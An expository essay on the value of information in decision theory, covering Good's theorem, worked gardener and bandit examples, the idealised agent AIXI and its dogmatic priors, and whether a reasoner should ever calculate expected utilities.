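# The value of information, and what changes when an agent's own thinking is part of what it optimises

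## Agents outside their environment and agents inside it

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its choice will lead to. An agent is anything that picks among actions to bring about some results rather than others, such as a person, a company or a chess program. Some actions serve mainly to find things out, as when a doctor orders a blood test before prescribing or an oil company drills a trial well before buying the field. The value of information is the expected utility of choosing after learning something, minus the expected utility of choosing now.

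The usual theory of the value of information assumes that an agent reasons from outside the problem, makes no mistakes, uses no time or resources in thinking, and will reason tomorrow as it does today. These assumptions are mostly harmless for a doctor considering a blood test. They stop being harmless when the agent is uncertain about its own thinking, such as whether another hour on the problem would be worthwhile or whether to trust a conclusion it expects to reach next week. People and computers face such questions because their thinking happens inside the world they are trying to affect.

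### A gardener's choice

A gardener has put out seedlings in spring and must decide before dark whether to cover them. Her two acts are covering them and leaving them uncovered. The two states of the world that matter are "frost" and "no frost", and she does not control which one occurs. Each act has an outcome in each state, and a utility is a number for how good that outcome is to her. Covering the seedlings always saves them but takes an hour of her evening.

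| | Frost | No frost |
|---|---|---|
| Cover | 8 | 8 |
| Leave | 0 | 10 |

Her credence in frost (her degree of belief, expressed as a probability) is 0.3. The expected utility of an act is the average of its utilities, weighted by her credences in the states. Leaving the seedlings uncovered has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, and covering them has an expected utility of 8. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the rule as "choose the act with the highest expected utility", so she should cover them.

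Before she fetches the covers, she looks at the sky. She knows from past years that the sky is overcast on 80% of the evenings before a frost-free night and on 20% of the evenings before a frost. Bayes' theorem gives the rule for updating, which means changing one's credences in response to evidence. She multiplies her credence in each state by the probability of the evidence in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the sky is overcast, frost gets 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 and no frost gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so her credence in frost drops to 0.06/0.62, or about 0.10. Leaving the seedlings uncovered is now worth about 9, and she doesn't need the covers. If the sky is clear, her credence in frost rises to about 0.63, and she covers the seedlings.

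Looking at the sky was valuable because it could change what the gardener did. The statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never lowers expected utility for an agent like her. But the gardener herself is not in the table. Her calculations took no time, were correct and had no effect on the frost.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agency* (2019) uses two characters to show what this picture omits. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can also hold the whole game in his head. Since he may not know which game he is playing, he must hold every game it could be, and for each one he already knows what any sequence of presses would produce.

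Alexei may open a door for the value of information, just to see what is behind it. But he can only learn which game he is in, and he never acts to change how he thinks. Nothing in the game can change him, so he can regard himself as an atom, with no parts to look after.

Emmy is part of the world she is trying to improve, and this makes almost everything that was easy for Alexei hard for her. She will take exactly one action, and her choice is itself a fact about the world, so it is unclear what it means for her to compare that action with the ones she will not take. In the five-and-ten problem, for example, an agent that can prove things about itself ends up choosing five dollars over ten. Emmy is also smaller than her world and cannot store even one accurate model of it, whereas the gardener's way of updating starts from a complete list of possible states. She can also improve her own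 reasoning, but then has to make sure the changes really help.

Demski and Garrabrant call agents like Alexei dualistic because they are separate from their environment and interact with it only through actions and observations. They list four features of embedded agents like Emmy: such agents have no well-defined input and output channels, are smaller than their environment, can reason about and improve themselves, and are made of the same sort of parts as everything else. Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these features as four separate problems. For instance, a world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, which would make it unclear which outputs are the agent's own.

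Hibbard points out in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) that real agents also depend on their environment for resources, and that the environment can spy on them, manipulate them and damage them. An agent that takes account of its limits will therefore choose some actions just to increase its ability to observe, act and compute.

### AIXI, an exact model of Alexei

The computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed a mathematical agent called AIXI in 2000, and it fits Alexei closely. In each cycle, AIXI acts and its environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI does not know what the environment is, but it assumes that some computer program generates it. It considers every such program, gives more weight to shorter ones and drops any whose output does not match what it has seen. Then it takes the action with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will also choose the best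 action in every later cycle.

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version in one line:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \,[\,r_k + \cdots + r_m\,] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

- $k$ is the current cycle and $m$ is the last cycle of the agent's life.
- $a_k$ is the action in cycle $k$; $o_k$ and $r_k$ are the observation and the reward that follow it.
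- $q$ is a program, a candidate for being the environment.
- $U$ is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. $U(q, a_1 \ldots a_m)$ is the output of $q$ when the agent's actions are $a_1$ to $a_m$.
- The condition under the last sum keeps only those programs whose output matches both the history so far and the possible future under consideration.
- $\ell(q)$ is the length of $q$ in bits, and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its weight. A program ten bits longer than another gets about a thousandth of the weight.
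- $r_k + \cdots + r_m$ is the total reward from now until the end.
- $\max$ picks the best action at a step, $\sum$ averages over what the environment might return, and $\arg\max$ yields the action that makes everything to its right as large as possible.

This is the gardener's calculation on an enormous scale. The programs are the states, their weights serve as credences, and dropping the refuted programs is updating. The formula can skip rescaling the weights because that wouldn't change which action is best. It includes the value of information because each later $\max$ is inside the sums over earlier observations, so a later action can depend on what the agent has seen by then. An action that earns nothing now but lets the agent tell two programs apart gets credit for the better choices it makes possible, without a separate bonus for curiosity.

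*From AGI to ASI (2026)* states the main result about AIXI, which is that it maximises expected cumulative reward, averaged over all computable environments with these weights. AIXI therefore has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, a proposed measure of machine intelligence that uses the same average. The result is less impressive than it sounds, because AIXI is defined as the agent that maximises that average.

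### Why no computer can run AIXI

Leike and Hutter (2015) prove in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the sum over infinitely many programs has no computable answer, although some infinite sums do.

Suppose some program computed AIXI's choices. An environment could then run this program to predict AIXI's next action. The environment gives a reward of 0 in every cycle until the agent first departs from the prediction, and a reward of 1 in that cycle and every later one. This environment is computable, so it is among AIXI's hypotheses and starts with a positive weight *w*.

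If AIXI is placed in this environment, it keeps earning 0 and, because it learns to predict what follows from its own policy, comes to expect almost no reward from carrying on. The true hypothesis has predicted every reward correctly, so its weight has never fallen below *w*. Under that hypothesis, a single departure would bring the full reward from then on, so departing is worth at least *w* (on a scale where full reward forever counts as 1). At some point the expected value of carrying on drops below *w*, and an agent that maximises expected reward must depart. But the program that supposedly computes AIXI's choices has it carry on, so no such program can exist.

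The model can be approximated only in a weak sense. Hutter names uncomputability as its major drawback in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, and in 2012 called its actions "limit-computable", meaning that a program could produce provisional answers that eventually settle on the right one, though nobody could tell when they had. Leike and Hutter find that the actions are not even limit-computable by default, because it is hard to establish that two actions are exactly tied, and because the standard definition of value for an infinite future counts only histories that never end. The actions are limit-computable if the agent accepts any action within a small margin of the best and also counts histories that end.

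AIXI considers only computable hypotheses but is itself uncomputable, which is important for an agent inside a world. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence (2025)* notes that a world containing a second AIXI is therefore not among the first one's hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a "Cartesian dualist", after Descartes's separation of mind from matter, because its policy, the rule that takes it from histories to actions, is fixed and nothing in the environment can overwrite it. AIXI could learn that its rewards stop when a rock hits a certain box, but it cannot represent the possibility that the rock will make it choose badly.

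An obvious repair is to let the agent predict its own actions in the same way as it predicts everything else. Wyeth and Hutter showed that, on some sequences of actions, this variant fails to learn even a very simple environment in which the reward just repeats the action. But an adversary picks the actions in that proof, and the agent might never produce them. They also showed that the variant learns every deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Whether it would behave sensibly in practice is still an open question.

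### Empirical and logical uncertainty

Alexei can be unsure which game he is in, but he always knows what a given game would do. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes these two kinds of uncertainty using a computer that runs a known program and has an unknown output. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, the uncertainty is empirical, and only observation can resolve it. But suppose the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd. An observer who knows this has everything needed to find the answer, yet still does not know it. This is logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, and thinking can remove it without any new observation.

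Standard probability theory covers only the first kind. Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7, and suppose that φ is true. A mathematical truth follows from any premise, so φ follows from 1 + 1 = 2. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. A perfect Bayesian must therefore be as sure of φ as of 1 + 1 = 2, even without computing any digits of pi. This assumption, that an agent already believes every logical consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience.

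The traditional defence of those laws is that an agent whose credences break them will accept a Dutch book, a set of bets that together lose money whatever happens. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) take up the philosopher Ellery Eells's objection that a bookmaker only needs to know one logical fact that the agent does not to run such a book. The objection seems right, because losing a bet on the digits of pi to someone who has looked them up is no sign of irrationality.

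### Four assumptions about thinking

Treating one's thinking as fixed amounts to assuming four things together, and AIXI assumes all of them.

1. Thinking is free. It takes no time, energy or money. AIXI goes through every possible program between one cycle and the next, while the environment waits.
2. Thinking is already complete. There is no logical uncertainty left for it to remove.
3. Thinking has no effects except through the act that the agent chooses. A chess player's long pause may alert the opponent to a threat on the board, but Alexei can pause as long as he likes.
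4. Thinking will not change. The agent can plan on the basis that it will reason just as well, and in the same way, at every later step.

A theory can drop any one of these assumptions and keep the others. For example, a machine might need an hour to find the best act but always find it, having worked out every consequence before it chooses. If the machine has no say in how long it thinks, the hour only adds a fixed delay to every decision. Thinking time becomes more interesting when the agent can stop early with an unfinished answer, which means dropping the second assumption as well.

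Garrabrant and colleagues' logical inductors drop the second assumption but keep the first. These algorithms assign credences to mathematical claims and keep improving them without ever finishing, but their running time is not counted against them and they do not decide what to think about. Only the third assumption fails for a flawless reasoner whose mind a rival can read. Only the fourth fails for someone who knows she will be drunk by midnight and hands over her car keys at eight. An agent that can rewrite its own code faces a version of the same problem.

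Some variants of AIXI can be classified in the same way. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI, built one using a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers certain questions about machines equipped with the same device. This agent can include reasoners as powerful as itself among its hypotheses, which partly relaxes the third assumption. Wyeth and Hutter think highly of it but note that it still has unlimited computing power and that its treatment of self-improvement is unclear. Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further, modelling the agent as only a collection of bits inside the computation that is its world. Their model drops all the assumptions, and Wyeth and Hutter doubt that what remains is a useful theory of intelligence.

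## The value of information when the reasoner is fixed

Choosing straight away is worth 8 to the gardener, and looking at the sky first is worth 8.64, averaged over the two kinds of sky. The value of the information is the difference, 0.64. She computes both figures from the credences she has before looking, because those are the only ones she has when she decides whether to look.

### A test worth ten

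Suppose an agent must choose between a safe act, which pays 50, and a risky act, which pays 100 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. If it chooses now, it takes the safe act, because the risky one is worth only 0.4 × 100 = 40.

Perfect information would tell the agent beforehand whether the risky act will succeed. The agent would then take the risky act and get 100 with probability 0.4, or choose the alternative and get 50 with probability 0.6. Its expected payoff would be 40 + 30 = 70, compared with 50 without the information, so perfect information is worth 20.

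Most tests make mistakes. Suppose a test gives the right answer 80% of the time, whichever answer is right. The last two columns of the table show what each act contributes to expected utility under each result. Each contribution is the act's expected payoff after that result, multiplied by the probability of the result.

| Result | Probability | Credence in success afterwards | Risky act | Safe act |
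|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 0.44 | 0.73 | 32 | 22 |
| Unfavourable | 0.56 | 0.14 | 8 | 28 |
| Total | 1 | | 40 | 50 |

An agent that chooses now must pick a whole column, and the better column adds up to 50. If it tests first, it can pick the larger number in each row, for a total of 32 + 28 = 60, so the test is worth 10.

A less accurate test can be worth nothing. If it is right only 60% of the time, a favourable result raises the agent's credence from 0.4 to 0.5, where the risky act ties with the safe one. The agent has learned something relevant, but it would do just as well by taking the safe act whatever the result. Above 60%, each extra percentage point of accuracy adds half a unit of value, up to 20 for a test that never errs.

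No test can be worth more than perfect information about the same question, and the value of perfect information is often easy to compute. *The Value of Information and Control*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of an agent that must decide whether to call the fire department. The agent cannot hear the fire alarm and relies on reports of people leaving the building. Knowing for certain whether the alarm had gone off would raise its expected utility from −22.6 to −6.3, a gain of 16.3. A relay that let the agent hear the alarm would cost 20, so the agent should not install one, however well it works.

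### Good's proof

I. J. Good published his proof in a three-page note in 1967. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, if both are correct given their evidence. Good answered that an agent who can get more evidence for free expects to make better decisions with it.

Brian Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out the proof for an agent that can either choose now or first perform a free experiment. The acts are $A_1, \ldots, A_n$, the states of the world are $K_i$, and the possible results of the experiment are $e_k$. The value of choosing now is

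$$\max_j \sum_i \Pr(K_i)\,U(A_j \,\&\, K_i)$$

and the value of experimenting first is

$$\sum_k \Pr(e_k)\,\max_j \sum_i \Pr(K_i \mid e_k)\,U(A_j \,\&\, K_i).$$

In the first formula, the agent averages over the states for each act and then takes the best act. In the second, the agent finds the best act for each result and then averages over the results. Three steps show that the second is never smaller.

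1. Bayes' theorem gives $\Pr(e_k)\Pr(K_i \mid e_k) = \Pr(e_k \mid K_i)\Pr(K_i)$. Write $g(k,j)$ for $\sum_i \Pr(e_k \mid K_i)\Pr(K_i)\,U(A_j \,\&\, K_i)$, which is the entry for result $k$ and act $j$ in a table like the one above. The value of experimenting first is then $\sum_k \max_j g(k,j)$, the sum of the largest entries in the rows.
2. Exactly one of the results will occur, so for any state the probabilities $\Pr(e_k \mid K_i)$ add up to 1. Adding up the column for an act therefore gives its expected utility now, and the value of choosing now is $\max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$, the largest column total.
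3. Let $A^*$ be the act with the largest column total. In each row, the largest entry is at least as large as the entry for $A^*$. Adding up the rows gives $\sum_k \max_j g(k,j) \ge \max_j \sum_k g(k,j)$.

The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. The two are equal only if a single act is among the best after every result that might occur, so the experiment has positive value if the agent thinks there is any chance the result will make it strictly prefer a different act.

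The third step reflects the familiar idea that an agent can always ignore what it learns. An agent that experiments can plan to stick with $A^*$ whatever the result, and that plan is worth exactly as much as choosing now.

### The same proof as a picture

The theorem is easier to see on a graph with the agent's credence that the risky act will pay on the horizontal axis, from 0 to 1, and expected utility on the vertical axis. The safe act is a flat line at 50, and the risky act is a straight line rising from 0 to 100. The agent takes whichever act has the higher expected utility, so its expected utility follows the flat line up to a credence of 0.5 and the rising line after that. This curve is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points never passes below the curve.

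A test gives the agent a gamble over its later credences. The 80% test moves the agent's credence from 0.4 to either 0.73 or 0.14, and the average of these, weighted by their probabilities, is still 0.4. The value of the test is the gap at 0.4 between the curve and a straight line joining the curve's points at 0.14 and 0.73. The line is at 60 there and the curve is at 50, so the test is worth 10. With perfect information, the line runs from 0 to 1 and its height at 0.4 is 70, so the information is worth 20. If a test is so weak that both later credences stay at or below 0.5, the line runs along the flat part of the curve and the test has no value.

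Skyrms notes that Good cited Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer (1961) and Dennis Lindley (1965) as having partly anticipated him, and that L. J. Savage had proved a form of the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). Frank Ramsey had drawn the convex curve in the 1920s, on two manuscript pages first published as Ramsey (1990). His agent chooses from a continuous range of acts, like a doctor who can prescribe any dose of a drug. Any change in her credence shifts the best dose a little, so the curve bends everywhere. Ramsey concluded that information must have positive value unless it is irrelevant. The 60% test can be worthless only because the agent in that example has just two acts to choose from.

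In 1966 the operations researcher Ronald Howard imagined paying a clairvoyant to resolve an uncertainty, which became the usual way to picture perfect information. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff and Identifying Epistemic Actions in POMDPs* recounts that he was objecting to the use of Claude Shannon's theory of information to measure what information is worth. Shannon's measure depends only on the probabilities, so two equally uncertain questions count the same even if one answer is very valuable and the other is worthless. Learning whether the risky act will succeed gives an agent slightly less than one bit of information and is worth 20. Learning how a fair coin landed gives one bit, but is worth nothing unless some choice depends on it.

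### Planning over future credences

Agents often have several chances to learn, and the value of each depends on the others. Suppose the 80% test costs 2 and the agent can buy a second, independent test with the same accuracy and price. Buying one test gives an expected utility of 60 − 2 = 58. Buying both at the outset raises expected utility before costs to only 61.6, which leaves 57.6. The best plan is to buy the second test only if the first is favourable, which leaves 58.72. After an unfavourable first result, the second test isn't worth buying, because even a favourable result would only bring the agent's credence back to 0.4, and it would still take the safe act.

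An agent can find such plans by working backwards from its last choice. Let $b$ stand for its current credences and $V_n(b)$ for the most it can expect to earn with $n$ choices left, with $V_0 = 0$. Then

$$V_n(b) = \max_a \Big[\, r(b,a) + \sum_o P(o \mid b, a)\, V_{n-1}(b_{a,o}) \Big].$$

Here $r(b,a)$ is the immediate reward the agent expects from act $a$, $P(o \mid b,a)$ is its credence that it will then observe $o$, and $b_{a,o}$ is the set of credences it will have if it observes $o$. As in AIXI's formula, the sum over observations already includes the value of information, so the agent needs no separate term for learning.

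The standard example is the two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers, or arms. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar problem in which each action tosses one of several coins with unknown biases. The paper treats information as a means to reward, so an agent has to weigh the reward it gives up to gain each bit against the reward that bit later helps it earn.

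Suppose one arm pays 50 on every pull, and the agent knows this. The other arm is either good, paying 100 on 80% of pulls, or bad, paying 100 on 20% of pulls. It pays nothing on the rest. The agent's credence that this arm is good is 0.4, so the next pull of it has a 44% chance of paying and an expected reward of 44. The table gives the expected total reward for each opening move, assuming the agent plays optimally afterwards.

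| Pulls left | Uncertain arm first | Known arm first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44 | 50 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 157 | 150 |

With one pull left, the agent can't use anything it learns, so it takes the known arm. With two pulls left, trying the uncertain arm first lowers the expected immediate reward by 6. But if that pull yields a reward, the agent's credence that the arm is good rises to 0.73, and the next pull of that arm is worth about 63.6, which is 13.6 more than the known arm. A 44% chance of gaining 13.6 is worth 6, which exactly offsets the lower immediate reward. With three pulls left, the agent can use what it learns on two later pulls, and exploring is better by about 7.

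After one win and one loss on the uncertain arm, the agent's credence is back at 0.4, where it began. At that credence, it chose the uncertain arm with three pulls left, but it chooses the known arm with one left. Its attitude to uncertainty is the same, but it has no later pull in which to use what it would learn.

A built-in drive to explore would only distort this calculation. If a designer gave the agent a bonus of 10 for each pull of an uncertain arm, the agent would choose that arm even on the last pull, when it could no longer use what it learned, and would lose 6 in expected reward.

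In the bandit, a single pull of the uncertain arm both earns reward and provides information. In other problems, the agent may have to take separate actions to get each. *On the Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoff* includes a small maze in which the agent starts midway between two possible goals. The correct goal gives a reward of 1 and the wrong one gives −10, and the agent can find out which is which only by visiting a square on the far side of the maze. A planning agent begins by walking away from both goals to get this information. It does so to maximise expected reward, as in the bandit, and not out of curiosity.

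### Priors that make exploration look worthless

An agent that plans this way explores exactly as much as is worthwhile under its prior, the credences it started with, but it may still not find the truth. With probability 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, the uncertain arm is good but fails to pay on the first of the three pulls. The agent then switches to the known arm and never learns that the other arm was good. Switching was still the right choice given what the agent knew, because another try had a lower expected total payoff than switching.

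With a worse prior, an agent may never explore at all. Suppose the agent has credence 0.9 that the first pull of the uncertain arm will jam the machine so that neither arm ever pays again, and 0.1 that the arm will pay 100 every time. With *n* pulls left, the known arm is worth 50*n* and the uncertain arm only 10*n*. A longer future does not change which arm is better, because both values are proportional to *n*. The agent's credence in the jam also stays at 0.9 however often it pulls the known arm, because both hypotheses predict the same payments from that arm.

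This agent still conforms to Good's theorem, which covers only free information. If a mechanic offered to inspect the machine for free, the agent would accept, since the report would be worth 5*n*. But no one offers this, and the agent can learn about the arm only through an act that it expects to be ruinous. Exploration often isn't free, so the theorem often doesn't cover it.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that the same thing can happen to AIXI, the idealised agent that considers every computable environment. Its prior depends on program lengths, which depend on the choice of universal Turing machine, much as the length of a text depends on the language. For any computable policy π and any small positive number ε, they construct a machine whose prior makes AIXI follow π for as long as it expects π to earn more than ε, on a scale where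 1 means receiving the highest possible reward forever. They call such a prior dogmatic.

The construction mixes two hypotheses.

- The first has a weight of 1/(1+ε). It behaves like AIXI's ordinary mixture of environments as long as the agent follows π, but pays 0 forever after the first departure from π. Leike and Hutter call this outcome "hell".
- The second has a weight of ε/(1+ε) and is the ordinary mixture, with no hell added.

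The two hypotheses make the same predictions while the agent follows π, so nothing it observes while doing so can change their weights. Following π is worth more than ε under both. Departing from π is worth 0 under the first and at most 1 under the second, so its expected value is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. AIXI therefore keeps following π and never tests the first hypothesis.

The problem remains even though the prior still gives some weight to every computable environment, including the true one. The change of machine can also look small, since for ε = 0.01 any program for the old machine needs at most seven extra bits to run on the new one.

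Such a change would be harmless to an agent that only predicts. If a sequence is computable, a predictor with a universal prior makes a limited number of errors, and changing the machine raises that limit only by a constant, because the predictor sees the next symbol whether or not it guessed right. AIXI learns to predict the results of the actions it takes, but it may never learn what other actions would have led to. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third of the bits right, which is fewer than it would get on average by tossing a coin.

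These results weaken the claim that AIXI has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score, because the score also depends on a prior. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can come arbitrarily close to the lowest score on a measure based on a different machine. A policy of doing nothing can come arbitrarily close to the highest score if the measure is chosen to suit it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to a choice of machine.

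The dogma depends on both an agent that cares about the future and a hypothesis on which one wrong step ruins it. If AIXI cares only about the next reward, the threat of hell doesn't affect its choices, and it succeeds at predicting sequences. In a class of environments where no mistake is permanent, an agent that looks far enough ahead eventually learns to act as well as possible, whatever its prior.

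### Repairs and their price

One response is to rule out the bad machines as unnatural. Leike and Hutter agree that their machines are unnatural but know of no satisfactory definition of a natural one. Markus Müller tried to define one in 2010 by asking how easily universal machines simulate one another, but found that the distribution he sought does not exist. Requiring a machine to be easy to translate to and from a reference machine still leaves the problem of choosing the reference machine.

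A good machine would not remove the problem entirely. An agent is asymptotically optimal if its expected reward eventually gets arbitrarily close to the best it could earn from its current position if it knew the environment. According to *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Leike's doctoral thesis, an agent that maximises expected reward under any prior that gives every computable environment some weight explores too little to be asymptotically optimal. An agent that values early rewards more than late ones has to start using what it knows at some point, and any bias left in its prior then stays.

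Other agents are designed to explore more than their own expected reward would justify. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp explores in longer and longer bursts, and its shortfall from the best possible value, averaged over time, goes to zero in every computable environment. Another agent, Inq, explores with a probability that depends on how much information it expects to gain. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) proves that this probability goes to zero, because Inq can gain only a finite amount of information. If the future is suitably discounted, Inq's shortfall itself goes to zero, not just its average. No deterministic agent can achieve this, but Inq chooses partly at random.

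Such guarantees are weaker than they sound, because they compare the agent with the best it could do from its current situation. If it has permanently jammed the slot machine, every policy earns nothing, so anything it does counts as optimal. Leike and Hutter also point out that BayesExp has to take actions that, by its own estimate, are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) argues that an agent that keeps trying everything is likely to be destroyed or incapacitated. A later design, Mentee, gives up the guarantee and explores by following a human mentor, whom it consults less and less as it learns.

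*Responses to all criticisms of AIXI* defends the refusal to explore as "a reasonable feature not a bug". On this view, the choice of machine encodes knowledge, and an agent that believes an act to be disastrous should not try it. Its designers can correct a false belief by giving it a record of past interactions to learn from, which would serve the same purpose as the mechanic's report.

The first half of this reply seems right. Given its credences, the dogmatic agent makes no error, and a theory on which agents should maximise expected utility cannot require it to act differently. The second half works only for some priors. A record in which someone pulls the uncertain arm and the machine keeps working refutes the hypothesis that the first pull jams it, but only a record of more than a million cycles could refute the hypothesis that any pull after the millionth cycle jams it. The value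 of information is always an expectation under the credences that the information might correct, so calculating it cannot show an agent that those credences are bad.

### What the proof takes for granted

Good's proof is a calculation that the agent makes at one moment, with one set of credences. It shows that, by those credences, planning to choose after seeing the evidence is at least as good as choosing immediately. We need further assumptions, about the experiment and about what the agent will be like afterwards, to conclude that the agent will do at least as well on average if it gathers the evidence. Skyrms lists the main assumptions, and each corresponds to something in the two formulas.

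- The experiment is free. Neither formula includes a cost.
- The states do not depend on the choice of act. The agent weights the utilities of every act by the same $\Pr(K_i)$.
- The experiment leaves the states and the options as they were. The utilities $U(A_j \,\&\, K_i)$ are the same in both formulas.
- After seeing a result, the agent will update on it by Bayes' theorem. The second formula uses $\Pr(K_i \mid e_k)$, a conditional credence the agent has now, as the credence it will have then.
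- The agent will then choose the act that is best by its new credences. This is the $\max$ inside the second formula.
- The agent is already certain that it will update and choose in this way. The second formula gives no weight to any other way in which it might reason later.

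## Why a perfect reasoner would never calculate

Good's theorem covers evidence from outside the agent, such as an overcast sky or a mechanic's report. People also choose better after doing a sum, but the theorem gives no reason to do one. L. J. Savage, who had proved an early form of the theorem, discussed this problem in *Difficulties in the theory of personal probability* (1967). He imagined a person who must risk money on a remote digit of pi. The theory implies that people should act on all the logical consequences of what they know, so this person would have to compute the digit, even if that cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether anyone could improve the theory by "making allowance within it for the cost of thinking", or whether the attempt would end in paradox. He suspected a paradox but could not prove there was one.

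### A bet on a digit of pi

Suppose the bet pays 10 for naming the 87,653rd digit of pi, with one guess allowed. A computation that costs *c* would give the digit with certainty. Someone who has no idea what the digit is assigns credence 0.1 to each digit from 0 to 9.

| | Name a digit now | Compute first | Gain from computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence 0.1 in each digit | 1 | 10 − *c* | 9 − *c* |
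| Credence 1 in the right digit | 10 | 10 − *c* | −*c* |

For the person in the top row, computing the digit is like buying perfect information. The prize is 10 and a blind guess is already worth 1, so computing is worth doing at any cost below 9. At a cost of 9.50 it is a bad deal, even though that is less than the prize.

The bottom row describes a coherent agent, meaning one whose credences obey the laws of probability. Such an agent is logically omniscient, so it already has credence 1 in the right digit without having done any arithmetic. It would never give up anything to do the calculation.

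Ian Hacking, who replied to Savage in the same journal issue, pointed out that the problem is entirely general and not specific to pi. An accountant with every receipt may still not know the total, but a coherent agent with the same receipts would.

Icard (2014), in *The Algorithmic Mind*, finds two problems in Savage's remarks. The first, the problem of omniscience, is how to describe the state of mind of someone who knows what pi is but not the digit. The second is how to judge whether more thinking is worth its cost. Icard considers the second more pressing and believes decision theory can handle it without settling the first. That may be true for an engineer who compares two programs by their average winnings. It is harder for the person making the bet, because the figure of 9 − *c* depends on a credence of 0.1, which the standard theory forbids.

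### The argument that calculating is never best

In *Is it ever rational to calculate expected utilities?*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that an agent who wants to maximise expected utility should never calculate expected utilities if calculating has any disutility. Informally, the agent could avoid that disutility by immediately taking whichever act the calculation would select.

In the full argument, calculating is itself an option. When the gardener first decided about her seedlings, her calculation took no time, but suppose now that it reduces her payoff by *c*. She can cover the seedlings, leave them uncovered, or calculate and then do whatever the calculation favours. Let *q* be her credence that it will favour covering them.

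1. If she calculates, there are four possible outcomes, because she may end up covering or leaving and the night may be frosty or not. Each is the outcome she would have had from the same act without calculating, made worse by *c*.
2. What the calculation favours is probabilistically independent of the weather. Her credence that there will be frost and that the calculation will favour covering is therefore 0.3 × *q*.
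3. The expected utility of calculating is then

$$q\,[\,0.3(8-c)+0.7(8-c)\,]+(1-q)\,[\,0.3(0-c)+0.7(10-c)\,]=8q+7(1-q)-c.$$

4. This is an average of 8 and 7, the values of the two direct acts, reduced by *c*. It cannot be more than 8 − *c*, and covering the seedlings directly is worth 8.

The same steps work for any utilities and credences. The loss from calculating can vary from one outcome to another, as long as calculating makes every outcome at least a little worse.

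Calculating would not help the gardener even if it were free, because it never changes her credence in frost. This is surprising given Good's theorem. Seeing an overcast sky lowers that credence and so makes leaving the seedlings worth more, but when a calculation favours leaving them, her credence is still 0.3 and leaving them is still worth 7.

### Where the argument could fail

The assumption that calculating only makes outcomes slightly worse has exceptions. Some people enjoy arithmetic, and Schwarz mentions an agent who is richly rewarded for going left after calculating but punished for going left without calculating. He reasonably sets such cases aside, because the question is whether to calculate when doing so in itself makes the outcome slightly worse.

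The argument depends more on the assumption that the result of the calculation is independent of the weather. The gardener's credence that the sky will be overcast and a frost will follow is 0.06. If sky and frost were independent, it would be 0.3 × 0.62, or about 0.19, and looking up would be a waste of time. Schwarz defends independence for the calculation on the grounds that the gardener's own probabilities and utilities fix its result, and she knows that the weather does not influence that result. He allows for unusual exceptions, and a calculator whose battery fails in the cold would be one. A less contrived exception is a gardener who cannot say offhand how likely she thinks frost is. Years of evenings outdoors have shaped her opinion, so if careful reflection leads her to cover the seedlings, that is some evidence of frost.

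Independence also fails in Savage's bet, for anyone with a credence of 0.1 in each digit. The relevant states are the ten possible digits, and the computation returns the correct one. The bettor's credence that the digit is 7 and the computation will return 7 is therefore 0.1. Independence would make it 0.01, and computing would then be worth 1 − *c*, which is worse than guessing. Schwarz's argument applies to working out what one's credences and utilities imply. The bettor is instead working out a fact on which the payoff depends, so the argument does not show that an ordinary bettor is wrong to compute the digit. For a coherent agent this difference disappears. It has credence 1 in the correct digit and credence 1 that the computation will return it, and since 1 × 1 = 1, the two are trivially independent.

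The gardener's credences and utilities logically imply that covering is better. When several claims each have probability 1, the probability that any of them is false is 0, so all of them together have probability 1, and so does whatever they imply. If the gardener is coherent and certain of her credences and utilities, *q* must therefore be 1. The calculation is worth 8 − *c* to her, and she knows its result before she starts.

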